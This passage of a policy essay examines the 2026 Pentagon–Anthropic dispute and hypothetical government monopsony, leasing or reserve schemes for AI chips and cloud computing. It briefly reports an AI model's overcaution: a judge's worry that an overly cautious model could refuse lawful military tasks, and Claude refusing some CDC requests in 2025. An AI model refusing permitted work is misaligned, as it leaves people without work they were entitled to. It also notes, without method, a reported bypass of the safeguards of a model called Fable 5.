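That offer is the best answer to the complaint about a veto. A company that will not sell for one purpose does not control the army if the army can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. But the department was already using Claude in its systems, and replacing a supplier during operations is harder than choosing one at the start. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, centres his defence of the department on this problem. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

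### Two courts, two answers

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The department had first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. By the summer it no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

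Lin thought the two threats of February 24 could not both have been sincere, since nobody compels a suspected saboteur to supply the army. This argument is persuasive about sabotage but less so about the department's broader worry, because someone can think a product indispensable and still distrust the company that controls its terms.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the designation under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's judgment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

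The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person". Katsas's worry does not depend on remote access, because a model can refuse a task on its own if its training makes it too cautious. Something similar happened in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

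The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse expects it to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

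For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in their other business.

### How a priority order differs from a purchase

A company can normally refuse to sell, but under the Defense Production Act the government can issue a priority order, which the company generally has to accept and fill ahead of its other orders. The government still pays, and the company is protected if it breaks other contracts as a result. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

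Such an order would probably not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The regulations allow a supplier to reject an order if the government will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The department could have replied that a limit on what the military does with a product is not a term of sale in the usual sense, and that Anthropic had already loosened its usual policy for defence customers. Hegseth never issued the order, so no court had to decide the question.

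As with uranium, compulsion also has the weakness that it works only on things that already exist. An order might have secured the current version of Claude. But Anthropic improves Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, not through small updates, and the department would have been relying on unwilling engineers to do that well. A buyer that already fears a corrupted model has particular reason to avoid relying on them.

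Under a less coercive part of the same Act, the government can lend to companies, invest in them and promise to buy their output so that they will build new capacity. The Defense Department relied on that part for its agreement with MP Materials.

### Spending or legal power?

The money the department could withhold from Anthropic directly was modest. The agreement of July 2025 was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full set of sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, the sanctions threatened twenty times what the department could have saved by cancelling the agreement. (The estimate is the company's own, and it had reason to make the damage look large.)

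Most of the difference came from the sanctions' effect on other customers. More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin described the government's actions as an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power", because they went far beyond declining to buy.

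Spending still mattered. Hegseth's ban on contractors was frightening because so many companies sell to the military and want to continue. The pressure came from the whole defence budget, of which AI contracts are a very small part, so a state can threaten an AI company through its purchases of unrelated goods such as aircraft and boots. But Lin found that no law allowed Hegseth to give that order, and the appeals court's ruling concerned only the narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain. The government's lawful leverage was therefore much smaller than the threat that alarmed Anthropic's customers.

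Neither kind of pressure had made Anthropic drop its two restrictions by the deadline. A uranium mill that refused the AEC's terms in 1955 would have had no other buyer, but Anthropic had a large private business and could decide that the Pentagon's terms were not worth accepting.

The department had more success with other vendors. Hegseth said on February 24 that they had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. If those companies had already accepted "any lawful use" before Hegseth made his threats, the department got that term through ordinary buying. Drafts of their contracts from January and February would show whether they had accepted it by then or agreed only after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

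### Keeping Chinese models out

Congress may use federal purchasing against Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), from the news site The Record, covers a November report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' adoption of these models a security risk. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

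Such a ban would cost the Chinese developers little directly, because a company that downloads a free model pays them nothing. It would restrict American contractors, either by forbidding them to use a Chinese model on government projects or, if worded more broadly, by denying government contracts to any company that uses one anywhere in its business.

Congress has enacted the broad kind of restriction before. A 2018 law bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers as a substantial part of any system, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the company's federal work. Hegseth tried to do something similar to Anthropic, but by announcement rather than by statute.

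Enforcement would be harder for models than for telephone equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei router in a building, but a downloaded model is a file that a company can rename, retrain and build into its own product. A contractor may not know which model is used by the software it rents. A company with little federal business could also give up that business and keep a cheap model that works. The firms that depend on government contracts are the most likely to comply, and they are only a small part of the market for AI.

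## Whether a state could become the sole buyer of AI chips or cloud capacity

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a government to buy every leading AI chip, or all the cloud capacity that runs on them, though one may exist in such a large literature. Writers who look to the atomic age for lessons about AI usually draw on other policies. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 arrangement, in which a single federal regulator oversaw private industry. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) draws on the later system of international inspections and treaties.

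The closest thing to a purchase plan is a small one in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), which argues that a president could start a government-owned cloud without waiting for Congress to fund it. The Act allows the president to buy vital goods "for Government use or resale" and to back the purchase with a priority order. Purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, but the president can waive that rule by determining that there is a severe shortfall.

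The fund that Dodge has in mind would run out quickly. It can hold at most $750 million, apart from the current year's appropriation. That would buy 25,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken about 26 times that much computing power to China.

### Three ways to buy

A government with more money and a new law could try something closer to what the AEC did. The designs below are hypothetical.

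| | Chip agency | Cloud agency | Anchor customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sells | Chip suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | Owners of large data centres | Any company that wins a contract |
| Who may not buy | Everyone else in the country | Everyone else, above a set size | Nobody |
| How users get computing | They lease chips from the agency | They apply or bid for hours | They buy as they do now; the agency allots only its own share |

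The chip agency would keep title to every chip, much as the AEC kept title to the enriched uranium it leased to power companies. Google would be an awkward case because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and uses many of them itself. The law would have to make Google give up title to these chips and then lease them back. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

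The cloud agency would buy time on machines that others own. It could therefore start with existing data centres, while the chip agency would have to wait for new chips. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also reports that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use. Those developers would have to rent from the agency. But the agency could not save unused computing time for later, as the AEC could with surplus yellowcake.

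A state acting as an anchor customer would sign long contracts and leave everyone else free to buy. OpenAI (2025) told the Department of Energy that it supported "government offtake and guarantees". Offtake is a promise to buy a plant's output, like the Atomic Energy Commission's contracts with uranium mills.

### Private customers

The AEC had few rival buyers. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a market in which many buyers compete for too few AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. It had sold its most advanced capacity through 2028, and had sold all the output of a planned Arizona factory before breaking ground. By spring 2026, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more than it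 had several years earlier.

To become the sole buyer of AI chips by spending alone, a government would have to outbid every other customer for every chip. It would need a law banning those customers from buying them. Whatever the licence added to the AEC's position, a government's position as sole buyer of AI chips would depend almost entirely on that ban.

A state monopoly on buying chips would also be harder to enforce than one on uranium, because chips are worth far more by weight. A ton of uranium concentrate sold for about $17,000 in 1961, or around $180,000 in today's money, which would buy perhaps six leading chips. American export controls have not stopped people from smuggling chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's stock.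 Smuggling on that scale would not ruin a purchase scheme. It would probably be smaller inside the United States, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already tracks 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

### Taiwan

The AEC bought a lot of foreign uranium, but it could also build up an industry subject to American law. Most leading AI chips come from factories that the US government cannot inspect, requisition or order to expand. TSMC has begun production in Arizona and plans five more factories there as part of a $165 billion investment. In May 2026 the Arizona plant was making four-nanometre chips, but Nvidia's and Google's newest designs used TSMC's more advanced three-nanometre process.

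TSMC also makes smartphone chips, which have historically used much more of its advanced capacity than AI chips have. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple even when they pay less. An agency that was the only buyer of AI chips would still be one of several buyers of wafers, the silicon discs from which TSMC cuts chips. If the agency offered too little, TSMC could make more phone chips. The three companies that produce nearly all computer memory have the same choice, whereas a uranium mill had, at most, some vanadium to sell instead.

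The agency would have more power over Nvidia, which could not legally sell its AI chips to anyone else in the country. With demand at three times supply, a sole buyer could very probably extract far more profit from AI chips than from uranium in 1947.

The agency could also force down the prices it paid to factories that were already running, as the AEC could have done with finished mills, but then nobody would build another factory. A contract that prevented this would have to last longer than a mill contract, because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build.

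Washington can already influence what TSMC makes without buying anything, because US export rules apply to TSMC customers such as Nvidia. In March 2026, when uncertainty over those rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to a newer chip that American firms had ordered.

No American agency would control Chinese supply. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of this computing power, at least by rated performance. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

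### Plants, grades and licences

Chipmaking is more concentrated than uranium milling, which had 27 private mills at its peak. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. So few plants would be easy for a regulator to watch but might be hard for a buyer to bargain with, because TSMC could refuse an agency's terms, which no single mill could do with the AEC. When one buyer faces one seller, the price depends largely on which of them can more easily go without a deal, and TSMC has other customers waiting.

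The AEC could price any lot of ore or concentrate from its weight and assay. Computing has no such measure, although analysts often convert chips into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Because the average chip had become more powerful, a fixed price per chip would have been out of date within three months.

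Paying by the number of calculations a chip can do would not solve the problem. In one year, the world's capacity on that measure grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how chips communicate, grew 4.6-fold. An agency paying for calculations would have rewarded the wrong thing. The AEC, by contrast, kept the same base price for ore for eleven years.

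A working market for computing might eventually supply a standard. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, says it wants to help develop spot and forward markets for computing, like those for other commodities.

The United States controls chip exports but does not generally require a licence to sell chips at home. Some proposals come close to such a requirement. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) mentions a call by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to allow chip sales only to firms that can show they use AI safely and ethically. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept government oversight of their training runs. Under either plan the state could decide who gets chips without buying any, so a purchase scheme would need some further advantage to justify its cost.

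### What it would cost

The AEC's spending on domestic concentrate was at or near its peak in fiscal 1961, at about $300 million, when American GDP was around $550 billion. The table compares that spending to the planned capital spending of the four largest technology investors, with GDP at about $32 trillion.

| | Spending | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, domestic concentrate, fiscal 1961 | $0.3 billion | 0.055% |
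| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $740 billion | 2.3% |

The second share is about 42 times the first. Counting the AEC's foreign uranium would roughly halve that ratio, if the foreign uranium cost about the same per pound as the American. The companies' figure also includes buildings, power equipment and some spending abroad.

A chip agency would not have to build data centres. Suppose it spent $400 billion a year on chips and the servers that hold them, or 1.25 percent of GDP. It could sell them on at once for what it paid, in which case its net cost would be close to zero, but it would lose its hold over them. Leasing would keep that hold. If each chip lasts four years and the agency charges a quarter of the purchase price as yearly rent, its accounts look like this, in billions of dollars and before interest:

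| Year | Spent on chips | Rent received | Shortfall | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 600 |

The scheme would cost the agency much less than the purchase price, because rent covers new purchases from the fourth year. The agency needs to borrow $600 billion. At 4 percent, interest would be $24 billion a year, which it could recover by raising rents 6 percent. If it never repaid the loan, the interest would be its only lasting cost.

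The example assumes steady spending, which AI has not had. If the agency's purchases grew by half each year, the yearly shortfall would rise from $300 billion to about $540 billion in the fourth year, and by then the agency would owe about $1.6 trillion. If demand collapsed, taxpayers would bear the loss that companies and their lenders risk now, because they would own several years' worth of chips that nobody wanted to rent.

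An agency that leased out its chips would decide who got them, which would give it power over the companies that need chips as well as those that sell them. Using that power would reduce its income. Leasing to the highest bidders would bring in the most rent, but the chips would probably go to much the same companies that buy them today. If the agency instead set aside a tenth of its chips for researchers at a tenth of the normal rent, it would give up $36 billion a year by the fourth year. By comparison, Congress approved $30 million to continue the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, through fiscal 2026.

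If the agency charged everyone less than the market rent, companies would want more chips than it had, and it would need a rule for dividing them. Allotting them by past use, as the AEC did for some mines, would keep today's leading companies ahead.

### How quickly the agency would hold most of the chips

A chip agency would start with no chips, but AI computing grows so fast that old chips soon become a small part of the total. If installed computing power doubles every year and no chips wear out, one unit at the start becomes four after two years. The agency will have bought the three new units, or 75 percent of the total. In general, if the total grows by a factor of g each year, the agency's share after t years is 1 − 1/gᵗ.

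Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at the same pace, total installed capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch separately estimates that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
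| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2-fold (assumed) | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.5-fold (measured) | 60% | 84% | 94% |

At the measured rate, a buyer of all new chips worldwide would hold 84 percent of the world's AI computing power after two years. An American agency could not expect to buy them all. The United States has received about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and an agency that bought the same share of new chips would hold about 60 percent of the world total in the same period.

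A ban on private purchases would take years to cut off private supply unless the agency also took over existing orders. Companies would rush to buy chips before the ban took effect, and the chips they had ordered would keep arriving afterward.

Even with 84 percent, the agency would have less control than that share suggests, because the 16 percent still in private hands would equal all the AI computing power in the world on the day the agency began. The owners of those chips could still train any model that was possible at the start, and probably better ones, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. The agency would control who could train models that needed more computing power than those owners had.

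### How the designs compare

The AEC's contracts gave it a strong hold over output, destination, price and information, and almost none over working conditions. The same yardstick gives mixed results for computing:

| | Chip agency | Cloud agency | Anchor customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the industry produces | Can cut orders, but cannot make TSMC expand | Can encourage or discourage new data centres | Can make extra capacity worth building |
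| Who receives the product | Strong for new chips, none for old ones | Strong, including existing machines | Only its own share |
| Price | Strong over rents and chip designers, weak over TSMC | Strong over finished data centres, weak over chips | Weak |
| What the state knows | Who holds each new chip | Who uses how much, and when | Its own suppliers' performance |
| Working conditions | Weak, since most of the factories are abroad | Possible, since the data centres are at home | Its own contractors, if it writes the terms |

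The cloud agency does best on destination and knowledge, but its officials would have to schedule the daily work of every large AI company, and an hour on one cluster is not a good substitute for an hour on another.

Acting as an anchor customer looks weak in most rows of the table but may be the best way to increase output. Chipmakers have been slow to expand because they fear the boom will end. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. A government contract that ran for eight or ten years, whatever happened to AI companies, would address that fear. It would reassure chipmakers less if they doubted that Congress would keep funding it, and the AEC's changes of plan in 1957 and 1958 would give them some reason for doubt.

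The last row needs adapting for AI. Uranium injured miners before the AEC took delivery, while many of the worries about AI concern what people do with chips after delivery. An agency that leases out chips therefore has an advantage over one that only buys them. Its leases could require safety tests before a large training run, and it could take back its chips from a company that skipped the tests. Someone would still have to write these requirements into the lease and check that companies met them, which the AEC did not do for radon in the private mines.

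The same power could serve worse purposes. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, does not want the government to withdraw from AI, but it argues that the government is already using extraordinary power over the industry, including shares in key firms, for harmful political goals. In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth could frighten away some of the company's customers, but an official who controlled all new chips could have stopped the company from training its next model.

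### Control without buying

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that ownership matters less than who decides when a model is safe to release and who may use it. It predicts that Washington will gain that authority in stages, beginning with reports and early access to models. The government would then make some training runs and releases conditional on permission, and later direct computing capacity and take priority for hardware. Leaving the companies in private hands would avoid the constitutional questions and compensation disputes of an outright takeover. The article calls this gradual approach "soft nationalization" and argues that it has already begun.

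Events in 2026 support the argument. Without buying anything, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, acting a little like a regulator.

A state that can do this for almost nothing seems to have little reason to borrow $600 billion. But officials seem to have improvised the Fable 5 decision, and according to the article, nobody knows who has the authority to make the next one. An executive order in June rejected licensing for the most advanced models and set up a voluntary 30-day period of government access before release. Rules and permissions also cannot get a chip factory built, and the AEC's experience before 1948 suggests that a government short of supply will end up paying for more.

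### Public ownership

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that investors may decide the labs will never earn enough. Leading models are expensive to train and out of date within months, they perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a little behind. If investors did decide this, millions of people would still find the labs' models useful, so Schneier and Sanders would turn the research side into national laboratories and run the computing side as a regulated utility with local or regional owners.

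The plan avoids the problem of private demand because it applies only if private money has left. That had not happened by the spring. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. However, a company with growing revenue can still be unprofitable and fail.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, similarly proposes that Congress turn data centres into a public cloud if a crash leaves them without customers. The government would then be in roughly the AEC's position in 1947, as the main customer of an industry with few other willing buyers, and could probably pay far less than the machines had cost. It would also be gaining control of computing at a time when supply was plentiful.

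*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), an earlier paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, disputes the idea that the country should depend on its leading companies to stay ahead of China. It calls for publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and models, along with utility-style rules for private firms. This plan would not depend on a crash. A public cloud would give the government an alternative if a supplier refused its terms, as Anthropic did, and it would not require a ban on anyone.

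### The case against state control

Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers, criticized that paper line by line. He thinks the government could not afford the people it would need, since AI specialists earn far more elsewhere. He asks what would stop the industry from moving to a friendlier country, given that chip companies can design from anywhere and all depend on TSMC. He also argues that the Energy Department has succeeded for decades by working with private suppliers instead of replacing them.

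His point about talent is strong against a government that wants to build its own models. It is weaker against one that only buys and leases chips, because that work requires purchasing staff, engineers and lawyers but few star researchers. The threat to leave would also be less convincing if the United States kept its export controls, because a company that moved abroad would still need chips. But the more tightly Washington restricted chip exports, the more reason other countries would have to develop their own suppliers.

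In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI lab, makes a different argument through a story in which the government forces a lab step by step to do what it wants. Employees stop working late, a few important researchers leave, investors lower their valuation of the company, and customers drift away. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer among the best. jhallard acknowledges that the story is invented, but the mechanism is plausible because much of a lab's knowledge is in its employees' heads and they can easily change jobs.

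Most of this argument concerns pressure on a lab's staff. jhallard is less sceptical about hardware, since a rival lab can use seized or redirected chips straight away. The essay ranks prepaid government contracts as the quickest tool but rarely the most powerful, because money alone does not buy talent or speed. jhallard also concedes that labs are trying to automate their own research, and that staff would be less able to resist as the labs succeed.

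Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips, like enriched uranium, are a physical input that few can obtain. They doubt that controlling chips would be enough, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Each bomb used up its uranium, so an agency that controlled the uranium could limit the number of bombs. But the same chip can train one model after another, and a released model can run on chips that no agency ever owned.

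### A reserve of computing power

Officials and executives have mostly asked for less than a monopsony. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) set out a plan to draw on computers from several sectors in a national crisis, as a consortium of supercomputer owners had done for COVID-19 research in 2020. California legislators proposed a public computing reserve called CalCompute, which *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) discusses alongside schemes in other countries.

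Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the idea in November 2025, saying that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. In CIOL's *Let the market decide*, he imagines governments deciding to "offtake a lot of computing power". PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* quotes him as saying that the benefit should go to the government, not private companies, and that he did not want guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. Six months earlier, OpenAI had told the Energy Department that it favoured government guarantees for AI infrastructure in general.

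In May 2026 Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked congressional leaders for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, power and operators under government control. His best argument is that models improve within months but new computing takes much longer to install, so an agency that waits until it needs a model will have nothing secure to run it on. His example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could use an OpenAI model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. OpenAI has a financial interest in the proposal, since it would presumably sell models to run on the new machines, but the military's needs do seem to be growing. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a technology policy group, reports that classified use of one targeting system rose 89 percent in a month during a recent operation, and wants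 the Defense Department to have its own computing reserve.

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while acknowledging differences. Oil is as useful after ten years in storage as when it went in, and so was the AEC's uranium. A chip left idle for four years would miss most of its useful life, so a computing reserve has to stay in use, with the government entitled to remove other users in an emergency. The reserve would also need new chips every few years, which would make the government a more dependable customer for chipmakers than if it bought chips once and stored them.
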